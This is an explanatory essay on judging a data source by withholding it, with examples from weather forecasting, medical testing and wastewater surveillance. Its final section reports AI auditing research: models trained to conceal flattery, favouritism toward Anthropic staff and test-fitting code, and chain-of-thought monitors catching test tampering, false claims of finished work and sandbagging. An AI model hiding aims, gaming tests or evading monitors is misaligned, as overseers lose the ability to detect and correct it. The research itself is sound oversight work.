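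Neither comparison has a control run, since nobody can observe a 2020 in which the aircraft kept flying. Some years are harder to forecast than others, with or without aircraft data. Other changes also happened at the same time, and in a separate talk Ingleby lists new wind data from the Aeolus satellite, extra radio occultation data, and upgrades to the forecasting systems. Some of the new data arrived because of the loss. *Coordinated response mitigates loss of aircraft-based weather data* (Ingleby, Burrows and Healy) describes how weather services and private companies worked together to fill the gap, with Spire temporarily making its radio occultation data available. When people replace lost data, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the loss and the response.

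Weather centres can measure what an observation is worth with a denial experiment, in which they withhold the data and see how much the forecasts worsen. In 2019, ECMWF ran one without any aircraft data. According to *Drop in aircraft observations could have impact on weather forecasts*, this made 12-hour temperature forecasts over the northern hemisphere more than 9% worse at the heights where airliners cruise. The effect was largest in the first 24 hours but remained significant up to seven days ahead.

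The loss of aircraft data is therefore unlikely to explain most of what Chen found. The denial experiment showed the greatest damage at an altitude of 10 to 12 km and in the first day, whereas Chen reports damage at the surface that grows at longer forecast ranges. The missing reports would probably still have improved the 2020 forecasts, but by less than the 9% from the denial experiment, because over a quarter of the reports kept coming. Those remaining reports were probably worth more than their share of the total. Inside Science's *When COVID-19 Emptied the Skies This Spring* describes a test in which removing 80% of the aircraft observations did less than 80% of the damage of removing them all.

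### From a better forecast to a different decision

A denial experiment measures forecast error, not whether anyone acts differently. Meteorologists often examine the effect on decisions with the cost-loss model, a simple case of the value-of-information formula. A user can pay $C$ to protect against bad weather. Without protection, the user loses $L$ if bad weather comes and nothing otherwise. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather is higher than $C/L$.

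Take an invented example with 100 winter nights, on 34 of which the roads freeze. Without a certain satellite, the forecast gives only two probabilities of ice:

- 10% on 40 nights, of which 4 turn out icy
- 50% on 60 nights, of which 30 turn out icy

With the satellite, the forecast can split each group in two. The first becomes 20 nights at 5%, of which 1 is icy, and 20 at 15%, of which 3 are icy. The second becomes 30 nights at 30%, of which 9 are icy, and 30 at 70%, of which 21 are icy.

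The forecast is clearly better with the satellite data. A common score for probability forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where ice counts as 1 and no ice as 0. The score is 0.161 with the satellite data and 0.186 without them, so withholding the satellite data raises the error by more than 15%.

Now suppose several road authorities use this forecast. Each loses 100 on an icy night if it hasn't gritted its roads, and they differ only in what gritting costs.

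| Cost of gritting for one night | Nights gritted without the satellite | Nights gritted with it | Total cost without it | Total cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | 80 | 1,120 | 1,060 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 2,800 | 2,500 | 300 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 3,400 | 3,100 | 300 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 0 |

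The authority that pays 20 to grit its roads does so whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. The satellite changes its forecast on all 100 nights, such as from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 5%, but never moves it across 20%. The authority grits on the same 60 nights either way, so there are no discordant cases and the satellite saves it nothing. For the authority that pays 40, the satellite changes the decision on the nights when it lowers the forecast to 30%. Without the satellite, the forecast for those nights is 50% and the authority grits on all of them, at a cost of 1,200. With it, the authority leaves the roads untreated and loses 900 on the 9 nights when ice forms.

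The authorities at the two ends of the table also save nothing, but for a different reason. Gritting is so cheap for one that it grits every night, and so expensive for the other that it never does. Even a much better forecast would change the first authority's decisions only if it sometimes gave a probability below 3%, and the second's only if it sometimes gave one above 80%.

An authority that pays 40 would also save no money from the satellite if habit or fear of blame led it to grit the roads whenever the forecast included any chance of ice.

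## What happened when doctors and health officials worked without a test or a monitor?

A doctor who would give the same treatment whatever a scan showed gains nothing from the scan. Medical researchers can look for this by recording what doctors do with and without a result, then following the patients to see who recovers.

### From an accurate test to a healthier patient

In *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury ranked the evidence for a test on six levels:

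1. Technical quality: whether a scanner, for example, produces a sharp image.
2. Diagnostic accuracy: how often the result is right, for people with the disease and for people without it.
3. Diagnostic thinking: whether the result changes the doctor's view of what is wrong.
4. Treatment: whether it changes what the doctor does.
5. Patient outcome: whether patients live longer or better because of it.
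6. Value to society: whether the benefit justifies the cost.

In medicine, diagnostic thinking, treatment and patient outcome correspond to belief, decision and outcome in the release example. Researchers often measure a test's effects only as far as treatment, because trials that follow patients from the test to their later health are rarely feasible. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, accept a change in treatment as a step towards better health but not as proof of it.

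A perfectly accurate test can still leave treatment unchanged. Meads and Davenport (2009), in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*, list several reasons. The result may not move the doctor's estimate past the point where treatment is worthwhile, as with the flagged model at the 0.5% belief. The doctor may not know of a suitable treatment. The patient may refuse it, have no access to it, or already be receiving the best available care.

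A tumour occasionally causes psychosis, so doctors can scan patients' brains to look for one. A review of 24 studies for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, found that these scans revealed little that would change treatment beyond what doctors already suspected from the patient's history or an examination. Between 4% and 10% of patients also react so badly to a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner that staff have to change, postpone or cancel the scan. NICE decided not to recommend routine scans for everyone with a first episode of psychosis.

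A changed treatment may also fail to help the patient. MRI finds breast tumours that other imaging misses, and Staub and colleagues report that some women then have more extensive surgery. False alarms lead to some of those operations. Even when the extra tumour is real, it isn't clear that removing more tissue improves the woman's health. A randomised trial also found that adding MRI did not reduce repeat operations.

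Monitors can fail at the same point. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial of 150 lung surgery patients. For half of them, anaesthetists used software that predicts falls in blood pressure, and followed fixed rules on when to give fluid or drugs. These patients spent less time with low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury afterwards, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. With so few cases, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm to the kidneys.

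A test can also help patients without changing their treatment. In one trial that Staub and colleagues cite, scans for lower back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses but did not change their treatment plans. Patients who had scans still did slightly better, which researchers attributed to reassurance. A study that counted only changes in treatment would have missed this benefit.

### A plan before the result and a plan after it

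The most common way to measure how a test affects treatment is the before-after study. A doctor records a diagnosis and a treatment plan, sees the test result, and then records the plan again. Researchers count how often the plan changed, and each change is a discordant case involving the same doctor and patient.

The US National Oncologic PET Registry used this design to study positron emission tomography (PET) scans in patients with cancer. According to Staub and colleagues, the scan changed the decision about whether to treat more than a third of patients. Doctors could potentially have avoided three quarters of the biopsies they had planned. The registry's researchers concluded that access to PET should not depend on the type of cancer. But these figures count changes in plans, and some of the changes may have been for the worse.

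The plan the doctor writes before seeing the result is the weak point. Doctors know they can revise it, so they may choose "surgery" less carefully than they would if the operation were going ahead. Meads and Davenport add that a doctor may put off a firm diagnosis when another test is coming, or may be inclined to see benefits in a new technology. All of this tends to inflate the number of changes of plan. Doctors may also depart from the second plan, so Staub and colleagues trust studies of actual treatment more than studies of intended treatment. Because every patient has the test, researchers can't compare these patients' health with that of an untested group.

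Because these biases mostly favour the new test, a before-after study that finds no benefit is more convincing than one that finds a benefit. Meads and Davenport think a randomised trial is unlikely to find a benefit where a before-after study found none. The review of brain scans in psychosis therefore carried some weight, even though most of the 24 studies were poorly reported.

### Randomising the test

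In a randomised test-treatment trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two tests, or to either a test or no test. Doctors treat each patient using the information they have, instead of writing a hypothetical plan, and researchers then compare the health of the two groups.

Because the trial covers the whole chain from test to recovery, it can't show by itself why a result was negative. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, point out at least three possible explanations: the new test may not have been accurate enough to make a difference, the doctors may have used the results badly, or the treatment may not have worked.

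Such trials also need many patients. Hot and colleagues discuss a trial in which doctors used either an X-ray method or an endoscope to decide how to manage 126 people who had difficulty swallowing. Pneumonia developed in 14 of the 76 X-ray patients (18.4%) and 6 of the 50 endoscopy patients (12%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed 986 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

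A result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) cites the ADEQUATE trial, which tested patients in emergency departments for respiratory viruses. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 10% overall, but it fell substantially at some centres, stayed the same at others and rose at others, although all followed the same protocol.

Claeys and colleagues add that trials of tests often cost more than a million dollars, even at a single centre, and nearly half never recruit enough patients. They see well-designed observational studies as a cheaper alternative. One affiliation on their paper is bioMérieux, which makes diagnostic tests.

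### Randomising only the discordant cases

If two tests give a patient the same result, the doctor gives the same treatment, so the choice of test can't affect the patient's health through treatment. If the tests disagree for 5% of 1,000 people, only 50 of them can contribute to a difference in outcome.

Suppose also that 70% of these 50 people recover if doctors follow the new test and 50% recover if they follow the old one, while 60% of everyone else recovers. A conventional trial would put 500 people in each group, including about 25 of these 50. On average, 17.5 of those 25 recover in the new-test group and 12.5 in the old-test group, so the new test leads to 5 extra recoveries. But chance typically makes the two groups differ by about 15 recoveries, mostly because of the 950 people for whom the choice of test makes no difference.

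Researchers can instead give everyone both tests and randomise only the 50 people whose results conflict, treating half based on the new test and half based on the old one. The expected difference is still 5 recoveries, but the typical difference due to chance drops to about 3.4.

Fifty cases are still too few for a firm answer. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the two designs would need roughly these numbers:

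| Design | People recruited and tested | People randomised and followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Discordant cases only | 3,700 | 186 |

The gap is so large because the people with matching results dilute the effect. Hot and colleagues show that

$$\Delta = p \times \Delta_{disc}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in outcome across everyone, $p$ is the proportion of discordant cases, and $\Delta_{disc}$ is the difference among those cases. Here, a difference of 20 percentage points among 5% of people becomes a difference of 1 point among all of them. An effect 20 times smaller takes about 400 times as many people to detect.

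$\Delta_{disc}$ is the net effect of the old test's mistakes that the new test corrects and the new mistakes it makes, so it depends on how many there are of each and how much each one matters to the patient. Researchers can also analyse the two kinds of disagreement separately. It might be wise, for instance, to follow the new test when it clears a patient whom the old test flagged, but not when it flags one whom the old test cleared.

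Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, apply the design to a hypothetical trial of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes in infertile women. From published accuracy figures, they calculate that the two tests would disagree in at least 8.4% of women. They assume that 58% of those women would have a baby if doctors followed one test and 48% if they followed the other. Detecting that difference would take 780 women whose tests disagree, and researchers would have to test 9,286 women to find them. Randomising only the women whose tests disagree avoids most of the follow-up but can still require a lot of testing.

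It also requires every patient to have both tests, which is hard to justify if one of them is dangerous. Doctors know that the tests disagreed for every randomised patient, and this may affect treatment. The design misses any direct effect of a test on health, because everyone has both tests. Hot and colleagues mention a trial that found such an effect, in which infertile women benefited when a test of their fallopian tubes used an oil-based dye instead of a water-based one.

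Another option is to test everyone but show the results to the doctors of only half the patients, chosen at random. This is the closest medical equivalent of a denial run, because the data exist for both groups. Hot and colleagues describe a trial with 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. Researchers used ultrasound to measure blood flow in the umbilical artery and gave the results only to one group's doctors. They strongly urged those doctors not to admit women with normal results to hospital. Any direct effect of the scan is the same in both groups, so it cancels out. Researchers can also check later which hidden results would have called for a different decision.

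### A monitor that changed treatment but not survival

Doctors used the pulmonary artery catheter for decades before large randomised trials tested it. The catheter is a thin, balloon-tipped tube that a doctor threads through the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs. It measures the pressure there and how much blood the heart pumps. To measure the blood flow, staff inject a cold solution upstream, and a sensor near the tip records how much the blood cools.

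Swan and colleagues introduced the catheter in 1970. Forty years later, doctors still judged other ways of measuring the heart's output against it, according to *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* (Lee, Cohn and Ranasinghe, 2011). But its readings are not very precise, and two readings have to differ by at least 12% to 15% before the difference is likely to mean anything for the patient.

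Perry, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* that US use of the pulmonary artery catheter peaked in 2001, at 1.2 million catheters a year and a total cost of almost $2 billion. By then the observational evidence was mixed. Studies in the early 1980s had linked the catheter to better outcomes, but a 1987 study of heart-attack patients and a large 1996 study of critically ill patients had linked it to more deaths. Some doctors had called for a moratorium on its use.

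In 2003, the Canadian Critical Care Clinical Trials Group published the largest randomised trial of the pulmonary artery catheter up to that time, in high-risk surgical patients. In one group, doctors used the catheter's readings to steer treatment towards set targets. The other group had standard care with a central venous catheter, a simpler tube that stops just short of the heart. Doctors gave the first group more transfusions, more drugs to strengthen the heartbeat and more drugs to widen the blood vessels or lower blood pressure. Yet deaths in hospital, length of stay and survival after a year were no different between the groups. The pulmonary artery catheter led to adverse events in 1.5% of patients, compared with 0.7% for the central venous catheter.

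PAC-Man, a trial in British intensive care units published in 2005, found no evidence that the pulmonary artery catheter helped or harmed patients overall. Patients spent similar lengths of time in hospital and on organ support with and without it. However, 46 of the 486 patients who received the catheter (almost 10%) had a direct complication, most often a haematoma, a punctured artery or an irregular heartbeat.

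A 2006 trial in patients with acute lung injury resembled the Canadian one. Patients with the pulmonary artery catheter received more red blood cell transfusions and had about twice as many catheter complications, but deaths over 60 days did not differ significantly.

In Fryback and Thornbury's terms, the catheter was effective at the level of treatment, because it changed what doctors did, but not at the level of patient outcome. Lee and colleagues report the suggestion that doctors lacked a treatment plan tailored to the readings. This fits ESCAPE, a trial in severe heart failure that also found no effect on its main outcome. It had no protocol linking readings to treatment, and both groups probably received similar care.

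The suggestion fits the Canadian trial less well, because doctors there did aim for set targets. The targets may have been wrong, or the extra drugs may have helped some patients and harmed others. The trial can't separate these explanations, because its two groups differed in both the catheter and the treatment targets. The control group also had a central venous catheter, which gives some information about the circulation. The trial therefore measured the marginal value of the pulmonary artery catheter, minus any harm it did.

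Perry and colleagues report that doctors' use of the catheter fell by about 90% over 15 years in several settings. Heart surgery is the exception, with a median rate of use still at 80% in the US. No large randomised trial has tested the catheter in heart surgery, and guidelines advise against using it routinely in low-risk operations.

Perry and colleagues ran the PUMA pilot to test whether such a trial was possible. They recruited 149 low-risk patients at three Australian hospitals where surgical teams had been using the pulmonary artery catheter in more than 80% of operations. They randomly assigned 76 to that catheter and 73 to a central venous catheter, and let the doctors use the readings as they saw fit.

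The doctors refused to take part in the trial for only 3 of the 206 eligible patients. They could switch any patient to the pulmonary artery catheter if they thought it necessary, but never did. So teams that had used the catheter almost routinely were willing to work without it, at least for patients whose predicted risk of death was below 2%.

The pilot was too small to show which catheter was better for patients. Nobody in either group is known to have died within 90 days. Kidney injury occurred in 34% of patients with the pulmonary artery catheter and 19% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but a different outcome for a single patient would have made it non-significant. The researchers also compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one of them could easily have been significant by chance. They treat the kidney result as something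 to check in a larger trial.

### Why the observational studies disagree

Observational studies of the pulmonary artery catheter in heart surgery have had conflicting results. A review of seven non-randomised studies found more deaths and other complications with the catheter. Yao and colleagues report that in a later Korean study of 61,405 patients, the odds of dying were 24% lower with the catheter over 30 days and 19% lower over a year. The benefit appeared only in hospitals that did few of these operations.

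One likely reason for the disagreement is that doctors choose who gets a catheter. If they choose sicker patients, the catheter will look harmful. Perry and colleagues note that use varies more with the region and the hospital than with the patient, so the catheter could also look helpful if the hospitals that use it most are better staffed. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for a surgeon's unrecorded impression that a patient looks frail.

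The catheter studies show that adjusting for differences between patients can fail to remove bias. The 1996 study made such adjustments and still found more deaths within 30 days among patients who had a catheter, but randomised trials later found no such increase. If the harm found in the 1996 study was false despite adjustment, the benefit found in the Korean study could be false too.

The Korean result might still be partly real, because less experienced teams may gain more from the extra readings. A randomised trial that included both more and less experienced hospitals could test this, but PUMA recruited only at hospitals with long experience of the catheter.

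Better design makes observational studies more reliable, but their results still don't always match those of randomised trials. Claeys and colleagues describe a project that designed observational studies to imitate 32 randomised trials. The studies matched the trials on statistical significance in 75% of cases and on the estimated effect in 66%.

### Wastewater and COVID-19 admissions

Health officials can test some of their monitors as weather centres do, by repeating a forecast without the monitor's data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many agencies began measuring virus levels in wastewater. Infected people shed the virus before they are ill enough to need hospital care, so these measurements might give early warning of admissions. Two studies compared forecasts made with and without the wastewater data.

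*Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* (Hill, Alazawi and colleagues, 2023) used data from 109 treatment plants serving 13.8 million people in New York State. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) used national data from a network that grew from 28 active plants to as many as 133 during the study.

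| | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2020 to June 2022 | June 2022 to December 2023 |
| Forecast | admissions 10 days ahead | admissions on each of the next 7 days |
| Admissions data in the denial run | the figure for the day of the wastewater sample | up to 70 days of past figures |
| Other data in the denial run | share of positive tests, vaccination, population and health data, holidays | none |
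| Effect of adding wastewater | error 5% to 15% lower | no significant change |

In New York, adding wastewater data reduced the forecast error by 11.2% for the whole state, 14.6% for regions, 10.6% for counties and 4.7% for the areas served by single treatment plants. The last figure is the least reliable, because the model with wastewater data used 491 observations and the model without it used 3,228. For a county model fitted only to 2022 data, the reduction was 7.0%.

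In Germany, virus levels in wastewater had a correlation of 0.86 with hospital admissions eight days later, but the best forecast did not use wastewater data. It came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past, and its average error was 4.76%. When wastewater data were included, ARIMA's error was 5.42%. Including them reduced the error of random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, from 8.54% to 6.62%, but Radermacher and colleagues did not count this improvement as significant.

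The New York study found a gain and the other did not, even though New York's statewide correlation was much weaker, at only 0.42. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different measures of correlation and New York pooled results from several laboratories. But a high correlation with admissions doesn't make wastewater data valuable to a forecaster who already has other data that predict admissions just as well.

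Past admissions are data of that kind, and the German denial run included far more of them than New York's. The New York run included the current level of admissions but not whether they had been rising or falling, so wastewater may have supplied that trend. In Germany, ARIMA could already estimate the trend from earlier admissions. Radermacher and colleagues themselves suggest redundancy as an explanation.

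Both studies used seven-day averages of admissions, which also made past admissions a better predictor in Germany than in New York. In Germany, tomorrow's average shares six of its seven days with today's, which the forecaster already has, and the overlap disappears only when forecasting seven days ahead. The New York study forecast ten days ahead, where the two averages share no days, so wastewater data could add more to the forecast.

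Adding several weeks of past admissions to both New York runs would show how much the baseline matters. If the gain from wastewater disappeared, the two studies would agree.

The German study could have missed a real benefit from wastewater data. Radermacher and colleagues called a difference significant only if the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a strict test. Both models forecast the same 68 weeks, so the researchers could have compared them week by week, as weather centres do, and might have found the random forest's improvement significant.

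The value of wastewater data also depended on the forecasting method, much as the value of radio occultation differed between ECMWF's two systems. With ARIMA, adding wastewater data to past admissions did not improve the forecasts. A random forest that used only wastewater data had an error of 6.66%, almost the same as when it also used past admissions.

The New York figures may be somewhat too favourable to the models. Hill and colleagues tested their first model partly on records picked at random from the same period as its training data. This is easier than forecasting, because a seven-day average is very similar to the averages for the days on either side. The correlation between predicted and actual admissions was 0.89 on those records but only 0.33 on data from the following months. The German study always tested its models on later weeks.

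The relationship between wastewater and admissions also changed over time. In Germany, admissions peaked in September 2022 and virus levels in December 2023. New variants, growing immunity and changes in reporting could all have contributed. In New York, the estimated effect of wastewater was smaller in 2022 than before. Withholding wastewater data during one phase of an epidemic may therefore give a wrong estimate of how useful the data would be in the next.

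The German study assumed that admissions figures were available immediately. If hospitals report late, forecasters have to work with older figures, and wastewater data becomes more useful. But wastewater results are also delayed. New York's laboratories took two days to report 80% of samples and three days to report 90%, which cuts the ten days of warning to seven or eight.

Both studies measured forecast accuracy, and neither examined whether officials would have acted differently. A hospital deciding when to call in extra staff needs to know whether admissions are about to rise. In New York, rising virus levels in wastewater preceded only 56% of the rises in admissions.

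## What do AI auditors and monitors lose when a source is taken away?

Unlike doctors and weather forecasters, who usually learn the outcome, people who audit AI models often don't find out whether they were right, because nobody can say for certain whether a model has a hidden aim. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in a particular way, or set it a task on which cheating leaves proof, so that they know the answer. They then compare investigators who have a source with investigators who lack it.

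### One investigator, thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in February, made this comparison with 56 models. All of them started as Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The researchers trained each one to show one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it when asked. Some flatter every user, some give only positive feedback to people who work for Anthropic, and some write code that passes the tests for a problem that is impossible to solve.

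The investigator is also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target over several turns and write the instructions that open the conversation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model then judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target and configuration, or 896 runs per configuration.

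Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text out of the target. With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. With user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also has a version with a helper, a second model that writes many varied prompts and passes all the results to the investigator.

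| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Petri is an auditing program that holds many test conversations with a model. The investigator could read Petri's summaries and transcripts of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Honesty steering shifts the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, in a direction associated with honest answers.

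Each configuration had 896 runs, so chance typically moves the gap between two configurations by about 2 percentage points or less. The tools without a helper are therefore indistinguishable from ordinary chat. For these 56 models, Petri's 4.6-point shortfall is probably real, and honesty steering's 13.2-point shortfall certainly is.

AuditBench adds one tool to ordinary chat instead of removing one from a full kit, so these figures are not leave-one-out values. The difference matters when tools overlap. In one version of the model with hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8 runs. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, and prefilling or text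 completion with a helper raised it to 15. An investigator who had all four tools would probably lose almost nothing if one were removed. Healy and colleagues similarly warned weather centres about judging an instrument in a system with most of the others removed.

Chat alone rarely exposed the models that favour Anthropic researchers, and none of the five tools that work on activations helped. User sampling with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target kept generating users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Losing that tool could make the behaviour in these models much harder for an auditor to find, even with several other tools available.

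### Why accurate evidence may not help

This investigator did worse with Petri and with honesty steering, although more information can't make a decision-maker who reasons perfectly do worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate evidence in separate tests but didn't help the investigator succeed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

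The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Text completion reliably revealed some behaviours when a helper ran it, but without the helper the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs. The investigator also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also draw the investigator away from methods that work. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

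Finally, the investigator may have the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model wrote code that fitted the test cases instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was fitting its code to the test cases. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

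A withholding test alone can't separate a useless source from a good one that people use badly. An organisation that compared text completion without a helper to chat alone would find 34.5% to 35.0% for text completion and 35.5% for chat, and would cancel text completion. With a helper, though, text completion gives the best result in the benchmark. Before cancelling a source, it helps to check how often the investigators opened it.

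An average can also hide large gains and losses. Adding Petri to chat raised the investigator's success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users' mistakes, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on the model that puts animal welfare first. If the harm comes from distraction, it might help to let the investigator finish with chat before it reads Petri's summaries. AuditBench doesn't test this because it offered both from the start.

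### The same tools on differently trained models

A tool's value also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. To stop the models from confessing, they trained some to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and trained the rest with a method that also penalised confessions.

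The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the penalty to 51.3% for models trained on documents without it.

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without the penalty and 82.6% on those with it. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This may be because a model trained on documents about itself can reproduce them when it continues raw text. On the hardest targets, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

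The five tools that work on activations show the same pattern. On the easiest targets, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. Most of these tools are worth having if an auditor expects a real hidden aim to resemble the easiest targets, but an auditor who expects it to resemble the hardest should expect very little from any of them. The tools were tuned on 12 of the 56 models, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new targets.

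### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Auditors can question a model for as long as they like, but a monitor has to judge the record of a particular task. That record includes the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, and its final answer. For models that reason in writing, it can also include the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It also explains that the reasoning may include things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat, because developers train models on the quality of the final answer and don't usually grade the reasoning directly.

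In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, extended the comparison to a large set of tests at OpenAI. The set has 13 evaluations with 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The monitor gets the whole record in the control run, only the chain of thought in one denial run, and only the actions and final answer in the other.

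The researchers needed cases in which they knew what the model had done, and they got them in three ways:

- Intervention tests change something in the task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The change might be a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find signs of it.
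- Outcome tests look for a property that the result itself reveals. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have tampered with them.

The last method depends on the task being impossible, since an honest solution would otherwise count as cheating. Other environments had labeling problems too. When a model attempted a forbidden side task and failed, monitors often flagged the attempt, but the grader counted the flag as a false alarm. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases.

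Hints need more care, because a model may choose D with or without one. Suppose it picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The share of those hinted answers that must be due to the hint is at least

$$R = \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

Because nobody can tell which individual answers make up that 71%, Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. The true share can be higher. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed at random among four options, the hint would account for 94% of the hinted answers.

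The researchers told the monitor that the model had a hint in every case, even when it didn't, so that the monitor couldn't rely on noticing whether a hint was there. They also wrote some records in which the model mentions the hint but gives the hinted answer for another reason. The monitor rarely flagged these, so it wasn't just checking whether the model mentioned the hint and gave the hinted answer.

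The basic score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Unlike overall accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so models are easier to compare.

Monitors got middling scores when they saw only the actions and final answer. They did significantly better with only the chain of thought, and generally best with the whole record. So taking away the reasoning lowered scores more than taking away the actions. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning gave monitors a substantial advantage in almost every setting.

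The size of the advantage varied. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models tested when the monitor saw only its reasoning, but relatively high when the monitor saw only its actions. In tests where a tool failed and the model falsely claimed to have finished the job, some of the misbehaviour left no sign in the reasoning, probably because such a lie is simple enough that the model doesn't need to work it out in writing.

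Letting a monitor think for longer also improved its score, especially if it could read the monitored model's chain of thought. An organisation with a very small monitoring budget might therefore gain less from access to the chain of thought than OpenAI did.

Seeing more of the record didn't always help the monitor. While monitoring training runs, Guan and colleagues saw a few cases in which text in the final response misled it. They suggest studying whether monitors that see different parts of the record make different mistakes. If they do, combining them could help. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may follow the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since released most of the datasets, so others can check whether this is so by using different monitors.

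### When the reasoning contains less

The value of the reasoning can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same three comparisons for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors with the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors with only the actions. But monitors with the whole record scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most output lengths, while monitors with only the actions scored higher on Astra. The gap between those two scores is the leave-one-out value of the reasoning, and it seems to be smaller for Astra than for Sol.

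Astra tends to write less, and what it writes is less informative. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the difference between the models disappeared at the longer lengths, but it remained in a few environments. For example, adding a patient's own opinion to a medical case shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

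Some of the improvement in monitoring from actions alone is real. In that medical test and one other, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. But in a test of whether the model asks for permission, the difference came mainly from the monitor missing two of Sol's violations. The scores may therefore overstate how much the gap narrowed.

How much the reasoning matters also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would often be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning. But if a model does badly on a safety research task, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability. A developer that monitors only for deleted data could therefore reasonably value the same chain of thought much less than one that monitors for deliberate underperformance.

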